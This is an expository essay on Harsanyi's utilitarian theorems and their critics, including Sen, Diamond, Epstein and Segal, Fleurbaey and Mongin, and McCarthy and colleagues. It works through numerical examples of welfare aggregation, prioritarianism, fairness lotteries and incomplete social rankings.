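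On Nebel's reading, the weighted sum makes sense even if nobody can compare Ann's welfare with Bob's. But then it makes no sense to ask whether their weights are equal, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a price per kilo equals a price per litre. A utilitarian who wants everyone to count equally still needs a way to compare different people's welfare.

Harsanyi's own position in 1955 was close to Nebel's. He thought that a rational person acts as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when his evidence is too thin to fix them objectively. Similarly, he thought, someone whose value judgements are rational and impartial acts as if he compared people's utilities quantitatively, even if he lacks the facts to do so objectively.

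### The impartial observer

In 1953, Harsanyi proposed that we judge social welfare by choosing as if we had an equal chance of being anyone. This proposal leads to another argument, in which the comparisons between people are explicit. If the observer making this choice takes Ann's place, she gets Ann's tastes and other traits as well as Ann's fruit. The outcomes of her lotteries are therefore combinations of a fruit and a person, such as "a strawberry, as Ann" or "a strawberry, as Bob".

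The argument has three premises:

- The observer's preferences among lotteries over these combinations satisfy the VNM axioms.
- Acceptance: when she is certain to take Ann's place, she prefers whatever is better for Ann, and likewise for everyone else.
- One option is morally at least as good as another if and only if she finds it at least as good when she has an equal chance of being anyone.

Suppose that the best outcome for her is being Bob with a banana, which has a utility of 1, and the worst is being Bob with a coconut, which has a utility of 0. The fruit matters less to her if she is Ann, with a utility of 0.2 for a coconut and 0.8 for a banana.

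Ann is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. By acceptance, the observer is indifferent between them too if she is certain to be Ann. A strawberry as Ann therefore has a utility for her of

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and a 40% chance of a banana, so being Bob with a strawberry has a utility of 0.4. If Ann and Bob each get a strawberry, the observer has an equal chance of being either of them, and her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.51.

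The same calculation works for any allocation. If uₐ is Ann's utility for her fruit on her own scale, and u_b is Bob's on his, the observer's expected utility is

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.6uₐ) + 0.5u_b = 0.1 + 0.3uₐ + 0.5u_b.

This is again a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. The weights are unequal even though the chances are equal, because the observer thinks the difference between a coconut and a banana matters less if she is Ann than if she is Bob. She has to make this comparison between Ann and Bob herself, because the premises don't determine how either of their utility scales maps onto hers.

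Acceptance prevents the observer from imposing her own tastes. Without it, she could decide that anyone in Ann's place is better off with a coconut, whatever Ann thinks. The economist William Vickrey published a similar theorem in 1945 without such a premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Mongin later said Vickrey's theorem had no ethical significance because it lacked this premise. Harsanyi only hinted at the premise in a 1955 footnote and stated it precisely in 1977.

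Two observers may disagree about how Ann's life with a banana compares with Bob's. Economists and philosophers call preferences among such combinations of a person and their circumstances extended preferences. If we want a single standard of comparison, we have to combine different people's extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2017) show in *Aggregating extended preferences* that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend using rules that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

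The philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but drew a different conclusion. His observers choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". They think of themselves as representatives of social classes rather than as individuals, may not use probabilities, and follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one arrangement gives two people welfare of 10 and 1, and another gives them 3 and 2. An observer who maximises expected welfare chooses the first, because its average is 5.5 rather than 2.5. An observer who follows maximin chooses the second, because its worst position is better, and would still choose it if the first arrangement gave 1,000 and 1.99.

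Rawls excluded probabilities because he thought using them here would require Laplace's principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to think one likelier than another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this objection spurious. In Harsanyi's version, equal chances are stipulated to give everyone's position equal importance, not inferred from the observer's ignorance. Rawls also thought the special features of the observer's situation justify extreme caution, and Greaves sees the dispute as one between standard decision theory and a highly non-standard alternative. A critic of Harsanyi can still deny that a self-interested person's choice behind a veil shows what is good overall, whichever decision rule that person uses.

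An observer who rejects maximin need not maximise average welfare either, because expected utility theory allows her to be very cautious. If her utility at welfare level w is −1/w, the first arrangement gives −0.1 and −1, an average of −0.55, while the second gives about −0.33 and −0.5, an average of about −0.42. She therefore chooses the second, as Rawls's observer does, without breaking any VNM axiom. Until we know how her utility relates to welfare, we cannot use Harsanyi's argument to determine which arrangement is better.

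### Is VNM utility a measure of welfare?

A person's VNM utilities come from her rankings of lotteries. Even if those rankings match what is better or worse for her, they do not show that twice the difference in utility is twice the difference in welfare. Sen and Weymark raised this problem against both of Harsanyi's arguments. In 1986 Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum. He regarded the aggregation theorem as mainly a representation theorem, a result about which formulas can describe a given ranking.

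Suppose everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. With equal weights, society then ranks outcomes by the sum of these square roots.

| Welfare of Ann and Bob | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 4.47 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the first two outcomes and thinks the third is twice as good as either. The society in the table prefers the first to the second and is indifferent between the first and the third. In this example, Harsanyi's premises and impartiality all hold, but utilitarianism is false.

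This society's view is prioritarianism, which gives more importance to benefits for people who are worse off. Raising someone's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the social total, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.16, because the square root is concave, meaning its slope falls as welfare rises. The importance of a gain for Ann depends on her own absolute level of welfare, not on whether Bob is above or below her. If VNM utility were instead the square of welfare, society would give priority to the better off, and would prefer welfare levels of 10 and 0, which total 100 in utility, to 5 and 5, which total 50.

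The same function also describes what is good for one person under risk. If Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare, a certain welfare of 5 has a utility of 2.24. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 1.58, which makes it exactly as good for her as a certain welfare of 2.5. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, the theorem therefore connects risk in a single life with inequality between lives, whether or not it supports utilitarianism. Anyone who accepts its premises and impartiality must be a prioritarian if caution about welfare is better for each person. They must be a utilitarian if neutrality is better, so that a certain welfare of 5 is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 10 or 0.

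Weymark added that we are not obliged to describe Ann's preferences with VNM utilities at all. Let z be the square of her VNM utility. If her VNM utilities are never negative, z gives the same ranking of outcomes. If we describe Bob in the same way, the social ranking that was a sum of VNM utilities becomes

√zₐ + √z_b,

which is no longer linear in the numbers that describe individuals. Nothing about society has changed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Weymark's conclusion that the curvature of the social welfare function has no significance, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of representation.

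Harsanyi replied to Sen more than once, without much sympathy. He thought that anyone who always chose the policy with the greatest weighted sum of VNM utilities was a utilitarian, and that denying this by giving the name "welfare" to some other quantity was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In the square-root case, Harsanyi and a prioritarian would choose the same policies. Harsanyi would say that these policies maximise total welfare, measured by VNM utility, and the prioritarian would say that they give priority to the worse off. Sen thought the second description could be correct, because people have views about the size of welfare differences that do not come from lotteries. He imagined a critic asking what his own welfare numbers stood for, and answered that they reflected his introspection.

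### Bernoulli's hypothesis

We can close the gap by assuming that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. If it holds, Ann's expected welfare and her expected VNM utility rank all her lotteries in the same order. VNM utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so her utility must be a positive multiple of her welfare plus a constant. Together with Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, this gives utilitarianism.

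The hypothesis rules out any caution about welfare itself. A certain welfare of 50 must be as good for Ann as an even chance of 100 or 0, and a 51% chance of 100, and 0 otherwise, must be better. The hypothesis still allows caution about money. If an extra pound adds less to Ann's welfare the richer she is, it may be better for her to refuse a fair bet in pounds. But Broome concedes that the hypothesis is implausible at first sight, and Sen's side can argue that adopting it assumes what Harsanyi needed to prove.

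Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality about welfare. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, everyone must have the same VNM utility function of welfare, and so the same attitude to risks in welfare. If everyone must share one attitude, neutrality seems a natural choice because it favours neither caution nor boldness.

This argument makes risk neutrality stand out among the candidates, but a prioritarian can reply that moderate caution is right for everyone. It is also odd that everyone must share the same attitude to risk. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare and Bob's is equal to his welfare. A rise in welfare from 1 to 4 adds 1 to Ann's utility and 3 to Bob's, while a rise from 4 to 9 adds 1 to Ann's and 5 to Bob's. No choice of weights makes both rises count equally for Ann and Bob, so impartiality fails. If we think that what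 is good for cautious people can differ in this way from what is good for bold ones, we have a reason to reject one of the premises rather than to believe that everyone should be risk neutral.

One can also argue for linearity without mentioning risk. The economist Eric Maskin proposed in 1978 that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we multiply everyone's welfare in both outcomes by the same positive number and add the same constant. The square-root rule fails this test. It ranks welfare of 9 and 0 equally with 4 and 1, since the square roots add up to 3 in both cases. If we add 7 to everyone's welfare, the outcomes become 16 and 7, with a total of 6.65, and 11 and 8, with a total of 6.15, so the rule now ranks the first higher. This will not trouble a prioritarian. She thinks gains matter most at the lowest levels of welfare, so she expects it to make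 a difference when the constant lifts everyone away from those levels.

Broome uses Bernoulli's hypothesis differently. He doubts that we have a clear idea of how much better one thing is for someone than another, as opposed to whether it is better. He suggests using the hypothesis to give differences in welfare a meaning. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, we can say that the apple is halfway between them in value for her, just as an apple's weight is halfway between theirs if a banana and a coconut balance two apples on a scale. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then true by definition, so it no longer needs to be plausible as a claim about risk, but utilitarianism also becomes partly a matter of definition.

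### How many scales of welfare are there?

Greaves gives this idea a fuller defence. Suppose workers have to store cubic packages in a room, and one asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger. But "twice as big" might mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and the answer is yes only on the first meaning. The way people ordinarily talk about size doesn't settle which one the worker meant.

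She thinks that "welfare" may have been like this before the 1940s. Utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, and they made some rough judgements about amounts. They all agreed, for example, that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for someone who is comfortably off. But these judgements may fit several different scales, only some of which agree with VNM utility. If so, the classical utilitarians' claim had no definite content, and there was no definite answer to whether they were right. In that case, Harsanyi gave "welfare" a more exact meaning without contradicting the old one, as physics textbooks did with "mass" after Einstein, when the word could refer either to rest mass or to relativistic mass.

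On this view, Sen and Weymark ask Harsanyi to prove that VNM utility matches a quantity that nobody has specified. Greaves therefore considers their objection a trivial dispute about the meaning of a word. She thinks it would be fair only if "welfare" already had a definite meaning on which it differed from VNM utility. In that case, she points out, Harsanyi's theorem would imply that utilitarianism was false, as it does in the square-root example.

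To judge whether the word was indefinite, we need to know what the other scales could be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several.

| Method | How it measures welfare | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person trade-off | An outcome is worth 1/n if giving it to n people is as good as giving one person the top outcome. | Value adds up across people. |
| Time trade-off | A state is worth 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in the top state. | Value adds up over time. |
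| Goods trade-off | An outcome is worth n if n units of pleasure, with no achievement, are as good as it. | Different goods contribute independently. |
| Noticeable steps | An outcome is worth n if it takes n barely noticeable increases in pleasure to reach it. | Only pleasure matters, and all such steps are equal. |
| Physiology | Welfare is a hormone level or a rate at which neurons fire. | Only pleasure matters, and equal physical changes always matter equally. |
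| Ranking of changes | An outcome is worth ½ if moving to it from the neutral outcome is as good as moving from it to the top one. | People can rank changes as well as outcomes. |

The person trade-off cannot help Harsanyi's defenders, because it assumes the adding up that he wanted to justify. Greaves finds the methods based on pleasure and on separate goods either doubtful or not obviously connected with how much a change matters. For instance, there might be many more noticeable steps between two happy states than between two miserable ones that seem just as far apart. VNM utility is more clearly connected with that, because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She tentatively concludes that "welfare" either meant something that agrees with VNM utility or had no definite meaning.

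The best reply for Sen's side is the ranking of changes, in the last row of the table. This method does not depend on pleasure, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the most general. It also resembles what Sen claimed to do when he consulted his own views about gaps in welfare. If people can rank changes consistently without thinking about lotteries, then there is a second scale, and whether it agrees with VNM utility is a question of fact. Greaves's examples of what everyone agrees on don't settle that question. A VNM scale on which people are risk-averse about money implies that a hundred dollars does more for the poor than for the comfortable, but so do many scales that curve more or less sharply.

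The choice of scale also matters in practice. Suppose a health service learns from time trade-offs that one treatment would raise two patients from 0 to 5 each, and that another would raise one of them from 0 to 10. The service cannot use Harsanyi's theorem to decide whether to add these numbers or their square roots without knowing how the numbers relate to the patients' VNM utilities.

### Fleurbaey and Mongin's defence

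Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen in the opposite way from Greaves. They assume an independent measure of welfare and try to prove that it agrees with VNM utility. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Each person prefers outcomes that give her more welfare, but her VNM utility may be any increasing function of it. The crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions, namely the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

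Transferring welfare between Ann and Bob shows how the proof works. A transfer leaves total welfare unchanged, so the utilitarian is indifferent to it. For example, she ranks welfare of 5 and 5 equally with 6 and 4, and 2 and 5 equally with 3 and 4. By Harsanyi's theorem, she must also rank by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities. Bob drops from 5 to 4 in both transfers, so his utility falls by the same amount each time. Ann's gain must offset that loss, so her utility must rise as much from 5 to 6 as from 2 to 3. The same argument applies to any other levels and to smaller transfers. Each extra unit of welfare therefore adds the same amount to Ann's utility, so her utility is a positive multiple of her welfare plus a constant.

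Fleurbaey and Mongin prove this for any number of people, using a theorem about functional equations. They assume that utility and welfare vary continuously and that people's welfare levels can vary independently enough. They then apply Harsanyi's theorem a second time and conclude that anyone who satisfies his conditions, even someone with no prior commitment to utilitarianism, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which they admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. They say they aim to answer Sen's objection, not to show that utilitarianism is true.

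They consider their argument better than simply assuming that VNM utility measures differences in welfare, because none of their assumptions implies this by itself. But the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about lotteries. Suppose again that Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. The utilitarian ranks the welfare pairs (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, but no weighted sum of square roots does. She therefore cannot extend her ranking to lotteries as the proof requires. If their utilities are linear in welfare, she can always do so by maximising expected total welfare. Given the other assumptions, then, the extension is possible exactly when Sen's doubt is mistaken.

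The proof does limit the positions open to a utilitarian. If it is better for people to be cautious about their own welfare, nobody can rank riskless outcomes by total welfare and also satisfy Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to exempt utilitarians from conditions he imposed on everyone, and they know of no other utilitarian who would want the exemption. Sen was not defending utilitarianism, so he can accept the conflict and say that Harsanyi's conditions may count against the classical doctrine. Greaves objects that if "welfare" has no definite meaning apart from VNM utility, adding a symbol for it to the theorem does not give it one.

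Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, reaches a similar mathematical result but takes it as a warning. Hosoya measures the intensity of an improvement by how a person ranks changes, a method that the mathematician Franz Alt developed in 1936. Charles Harvey proved in 1999 that, under conditions that look as mild as Harsanyi's, the social ranking follows a weighted sum of these utilities. Hosoya proves that if Harsanyi's and Harvey's theorems both apply to the same society, each person's VNM utility must agree with her utility in Alt's sense. The proof assumes that at least two people are not indifferent to everything, and that any utility levels different people reach in different outcomes can be reached together in a single outcome.

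Attitudes to risk seem unrelated to the intensity of improvements, so Hosoya suspects that one of the premises, Pareto indifference, is stronger than it looks. If a choice between lotteries affects only Ann, and she is indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, then everyone is indifferent, and so society must be too. Society therefore has to be exactly as cautious about Ann's welfare as she is. Harsanyi held that when we act for others we should follow, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in our private affairs. Hosoya thinks that such standards normally include greater caution, which Pareto indifference forbids.

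## Must social choices satisfy the theorem's axioms?

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 if they receive some good and 0 if they don't, and society treats them impartially. Consider three lotteries that depend on a coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Apart | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Together | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

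Each lottery has an expected total of 1, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks them equally. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, treat this indifference as central to Harsanyi's kind of utilitarianism. Many people don't share it. Apart seems fairer than Fixed because it gives Bob a chance, and Together may seem better than Apart because everyone ends up equally well off. Anyone who ranks Apart above Fixed has to reject the independence axiom for social preferences, while ranking Together above Apart requires rejecting Pareto indifference.

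### Diamond's objection to social independence

The comparison between Fixed and Apart comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

An impartial society is indifferent between Ann getting the good and Bob getting it. Independence then implies that swapping one outcome for the other inside any lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Making this swap in the tails column of Fixed gives Apart, so the two lotteries must be equally good. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, since Ann prefers Fixed and Bob prefers Apart.

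Diamond and Sen both found this implication unacceptable, because it means that only final outcomes matter, not how society reaches them. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate the appeal of lotteries with a criminal trial. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped put some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Judge Baldwin, who presided at his trial, said the victims should have been chosen by lot, because that is the fairest method and the only one that guards against partiality. Harsanyi could accept the point about partiality, since biased officials tend to produce worse outcomes. The point about fairness is harder for him to accept, because it gives the lottery a value that does not depend on its results.

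Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make an allocation fairer, and that even if they did, governments would not need to hold them. Accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random, and he saw no reason to think an official lottery fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". For example, few people think reshuffling everyone's genes at random would be an improvement.

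Another problem is that if tossing a coin is better than giving the good to Ann, it should still be better after the coin has landed heads and she is about to receive the good. Society would then have to toss again, and would never hand the good over.

### Epstein and Segal's quadratic function

Epstein and Segal answer these objections with a different social welfare function. They keep strong Pareto, continuity and the assumption that individuals maximise expected utility. In place of independence for social preferences, they assume two conditions:

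- Mixture symmetry: if lotteries p and q are equally good, then a 30% chance of p and a 70% chance of q is as good as a 70% chance of p and a 30% chance of q, and likewise for any other probabilities.
- Randomisation preference: if p and q are equally good, but someone prefers p and someone else prefers q, then an even chance of p or q is better than either.

They prove that social preferences satisfy all their conditions if and only if they follow a quadratic function of individual expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. The last property means that if two different lists of utilities are equally good, the list halfway between them is better than both. An example is

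W = (u₁ + u₂)² + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. This gives 1 for Fixed and 1.5 for Apart. If Ann's chance of the good is one third and Bob's is two thirds, W is about 1.44.

We can see why a quadratic function works by varying the probability of p from 0 to 1. Everyone's expected utility then changes at a constant rate, so the graph of W is a parabola, or a straight line in special cases. If p and q are equally good, the graph has the same height at both ends, so it is symmetric about the middle, as mixture symmetry requires. Strict quasi-concavity makes the middle higher than the ends, which gives randomisation preference. Proving that only quadratic functions work is harder.

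When a quadratic function of this kind treats everyone alike and does not depend on the common unit of utility, it amounts to

(mean utility)² − K × (variance of utility),

where K is a positive number. If K were 0, we would be back to ranking by total utility. But this formula needs more comparability between people than Harsanyi's sum does. To compare sums, we need only a common unit for everyone's utility. To compare values of this formula, we also need a common zero, since adding 10 to both people's utilities can change the ranking.

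### When should society stop tossing?

Epstein and Segal argue that once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Bob no longer have equal claims to the good. To show how a society could act on this view, they give an example with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money, of which a person's first is worth 2 and the second 1. If society maximises the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner then has 12 and the loser 2, so each has an expected utility of 7, and the product is 49.

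Suppose Ann wins. If society applies the product rule afresh, the planned division scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving all the money to Bob scores 10 × 3 = 30, so society will break its plan. To keep to the plan, society must continue to count what each person would have had if Bob had won, which is 2 for Ann and 12 for Bob. Averaged over both results of the toss, giving Bob the money when Ann wins leaves Ann with 6 and Bob with 7.5. The product is 45, which is less than the plan's 49, so society keeps to the plan.

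The same reasoning rules out repeated tosses in Diamond's case. If society tosses a second time when Ann wins the first toss, her overall chance is only one quarter, which is less fair than one half.

This makes the theory consistent, but it also makes choices depend on what happened earlier. Suppose two societies have the same options from now on, but Ann has just won a coin toss in one, and nobody has tossed a coin in the other. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, the first society gives Ann the good and the second tosses a coin for it. Epstein and Segal find this respect for past procedures compelling, but someone who thinks that only the consequences of a choice matter will not.

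Epstein and Segal's reply to the point about genes also relies on history. They argue that, from the perspective of people not yet born, nature has already allocated genes at random, so reshuffling them adds nothing. But they don't say when the relevant history begins or what weights people have at that time. Bob had a chance of getting Ann's talents if we count from before birth, but not if we count from adulthood. Although the theory implies that society should randomise between equally good options, it therefore often leaves open whether two options are equally good.

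Ranking by total utility avoids this dependence on the past. In the example with health and money, the planned division has the higher total both before the toss, by 14 to 13.5, and after Ann has won, by 14 to 13. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that among rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, only utilitarian ones satisfy a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of whether society analyses welfare before or after the uncertainty resolves. If we replace linearity with a concavity condition and add a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

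Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, responds to Diamond without giving up independence by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state. Bob losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from Bob being passed over. If losing the toss gives Bob a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, and the same is true for Ann, Apart has an expected total of 1.1 and beats Fixed. The social ranking still has Harsanyi's form, and it reflects what members of the society actually think about fair procedures.

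This reply works if Bob is better off for having had a chance. It is less convincing if he doesn't care how he lost and we still think the toss is fairer. There is also a technical difficulty. VNM utilities come from comparing lotteries that can give an outcome any probability, including certainty, but it is hard to imagine being certain to lose a fair toss. And if we redescribe outcomes whenever independence seems to fail, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

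### Egalitarian objections to ex ante Pareto

Epstein and Segal's function ranks Together and Apart equally, because it depends only on expected utilities and each person expects 0.5 in both. An egalitarian who cares about final outcomes will object that only Together is certain to leave people equal. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve have defended such views. The legal scholar Matthew Adler also rejects ex ante Pareto, but as a prioritarian. Prioritarians see no difference between Together and Apart, because they don't think being worse off than someone else matters in itself.

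Egalitarians and prioritarians face the same conflict with ex ante Pareto as the lowest-utility rule. Suppose the alternative to Apart is 0.3 each for certain. Ann and Bob both prefer Apart, but many egalitarians and prioritarians think 0.3 each is better than 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so they know before the toss that its result will be worse than the equal division, whichever way the coin lands. They can argue that an expected utility of 0.5 doesn't make up for this, because nobody will actually end up with 0.5.

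On the other side, Ann and Bob both want the toss. They have the same information as everyone else, and they agree that the coin is fair. (When people unanimously prefer an option only because they disagree about probabilities, we have a separate reason to doubt that society should follow them.) An egalitarian who refuses the toss worsens both their prospects to avoid an inequality that both are willing to risk.

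The loss can be large. Suppose an egalitarian ranks outcomes by the function

E = ((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)²,

which gives the utility that would be just as good if both people had it. An outcome of 1 and 0 has a value of only 0.25, so she would choose 0.26 each for certain over an expected 0.5 each. She would also pay to link people's fortunes together. If a version of Together gave both people 0.6 on heads instead of 1, its expected value would be 0.3, and she would prefer it to Apart even though it lowers everyone's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.3.

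If society faced such a choice a hundred times, with independent tosses and utilities that add up, choosing 0.3 each time would give each person a total of 30. Choosing the toss each time would give each person about 50, and almost certainly more than 30. An egalitarian can reply that she should judge the whole series at once. Ann's and Bob's totals would probably be close, so she would choose the tosses. But this reply requires society to know which choices belong to the same series, and it doesn't help with a single choice that shapes people's whole lives.

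Intuitions about Together are also less firm than the egalitarian case suggests. If 0 means death, Together has an even chance of killing both people, while Apart guarantees that one survives. Some people would prefer Apart for this reason, and they too must reject Pareto indifference.

As long as social preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, a different egalitarian formula won't avoid the conflict, because Harsanyi's theorem allows only weighted sums. Fleurbaey and others have explored a compromise that applies the Pareto principle only to lotteries in which everyone is sure to end up equally well off. Society must then respect what Ann and Bob both want when it chooses between lotteries such as Together, but not when it compares Apart with a guaranteed 0.3 each.

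### Dropping expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues show how much of Harsanyi's conclusion remains if we don't assume that social preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. They start with a single ranking of the prospects that a person may face, where a prospect is a lottery over levels of welfare. The ranking is the same for everyone, so it includes comparisons between people from the start. They then assume three principles:

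- Anteriority: if everyone faces the same prospect in one lottery as in another, the two lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if two lotteries are each certain to leave everyone equally well off, society ranks them as individuals would rank the prospects they face.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if we swap people's places in one branch of a lottery, the new lottery is as good as the old one.

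Swapping Ann and Bob in the tails column turns Fixed into Apart, so these lotteries are equally good by Two-Stage Anonymity. Apart and Together both give each person an even chance of 1 or 0, so they are equally good by Anteriority. By Reduction to Prospects, Together is exactly as good socially as an even chance of 1 or 0 is for a person. So we can evaluate an outcome of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob by asking how good it is to have an equal chance of each of their positions.

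The same steps apply to any lottery and any fixed number of people. McCarthy and colleagues prove that for every ranking of prospects, exactly one social ranking satisfies the three principles. That social ranking orders lotteries by how good it would be to have an equal chance of being each person. This is Harsanyi's impartial observer, derived from the principles instead of assumed.

If individuals' prospects do satisfy the expected-utility axioms, society must rank lotteries by expected total utility. Strong Pareto and expected utility at the social level then follow from the theorem, so this argument for Harsanyi's conclusion assumes much less than his own. It still won't persuade Diamond, because Two-Stage Anonymity, though far weaker than independence, implies that Fixed and Apart are equally good. Prioritarians will reject Reduction to Prospects, because they think society should be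 more cautious about a person's welfare than is best for that person.

The results are more surprising if the ranking of individuals' prospects violates independence too. In one of McCarthy and colleagues' examples, people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The value of a prospect is its lowest welfare level plus each increase to the next level, multiplied by the square of the probability of reaching at least that next level. An even chance of 1 or 0 is then worth only 0.25. Applying this rule to four people gives the following values.

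| Distribution | Welfare levels | Total | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.81 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.31 |

A is better than B, but D is better than C. In both comparisons, only the first two people's welfare changes, from 1 and 1 to 5 and 0. Whether this change is better depends on whether the other two people, who are unaffected, have 1 or 0. An egalitarian might explain this by saying that B loses perfect equality, while C is already unequal. Here, however, the pattern comes entirely from caution about individual risks.

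If people are so cautious that only the worst possible outcome of a prospect matters, the social ranking of outcomes is Rawls's maximin rule. Any ranking of riskless outcomes that treats people impartially is compatible with the three principles. Society is still indifferent between Fixed, Apart and Together, treats everyone alike and counts an equal gain for everyone as an improvement. But it need not rank by a sum, ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, or satisfy the Pareto principle.

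To see how Pareto fails, suppose Bob has a welfare of 1 for certain, while Ann can have either 0.25 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. Under the cautious valuation above, both are indifferent between Ann's options. But the social value is about 0.44 with the certain 0.25 and about 0.56 with the gamble. The social ranking would therefore favor the gamble even if Ann's chance of winning were slightly below one half, when she would prefer the certain 0.25 and Bob would be indifferent.

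McCarthy and colleagues call all these rankings "quasi utilitarian" and suggest reserving "utilitarian" for those that satisfy independence. They also prove that Two-Stage Anonymity and a strong form of the Pareto principle together imply a version of independence and an expected total utility formula. So anyone who thinks it can be rational to violate independence in one's own life must also give up one of these two principles.

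Giving up continuity has milder effects. Suppose that any reduction in the chance of the worst outcome matters more for a person than any improvement in the better outcomes. The social ranking is then leximin, which puts the worst-off person first and considers the next worst off only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence and the Pareto principle, and we can still describe it as maximising expected total utility. But each utility is now a list of numbers instead of a single number, and we compare two lists by the first entry on which they differ.

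### Leaving some options unranked

Completeness requires society to rank every pair of lotteries, even if individuals can't. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies the case where both individuals and society may reserve judgement. Each person has a set of VNM utility functions instead of one. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in her set. If each lottery has the higher expected utility on some function in the set, she leaves the two unranked.

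Suppose Ann and Bob again share a bowl of fruit, and a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 for both. Ann is unsure how good strawberries are. Her utilities for a strawberry range from 0.4 to 0.7, so she can't rank one against a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob's range from 0.5 to 0.8.

Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon proved in 2015 that, in such cases, the Pareto principle requires each of society's utility functions to be a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, plus a constant, with weights that are not negative. In the example, society's utilities for a strawberry must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.8. But society could use 0.6 alone and have a complete ranking, even though Ann and Bob both hesitate.

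Kurata and Nakamura think the usual Pareto principle ignores a kind of agreement. For example, Bob might prefer a strawberry to a lottery with a 45% chance of a banana, while Ann can't decide between them. The usual principle doesn't apply, but neither of them thinks the lottery is at least as good as the strawberry. Kurata and Nakamura propose a principle they call Pareto*: if nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society doesn't either.

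They prove that Pareto* implies the converse of the earlier result if there are two outcomes that everyone's utility functions rank in the same strict order. However we pick one utility function from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. The Pareto principle therefore limits which functions society can add to its set, and Pareto* limits which it can leave out. In the example, society's range for a strawberry must include everything from 0.5 to 0.7, where Ann's and Bob's ranges overlap. Under both principles, it can go no lower than 0.4 and no higher than 0.8. If Ann and Bob had the same range, society's range would have to be the same.

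Harsanyi's single weighted sum then becomes a collection of weighted sums, and society ranks one lottery above another only when all the sums agree. McCarthy and colleagues get a similar result when everyone shares one incomplete ranking. In both cases, some options may be left unranked, which gives a government no guidance when it has to choose between them.

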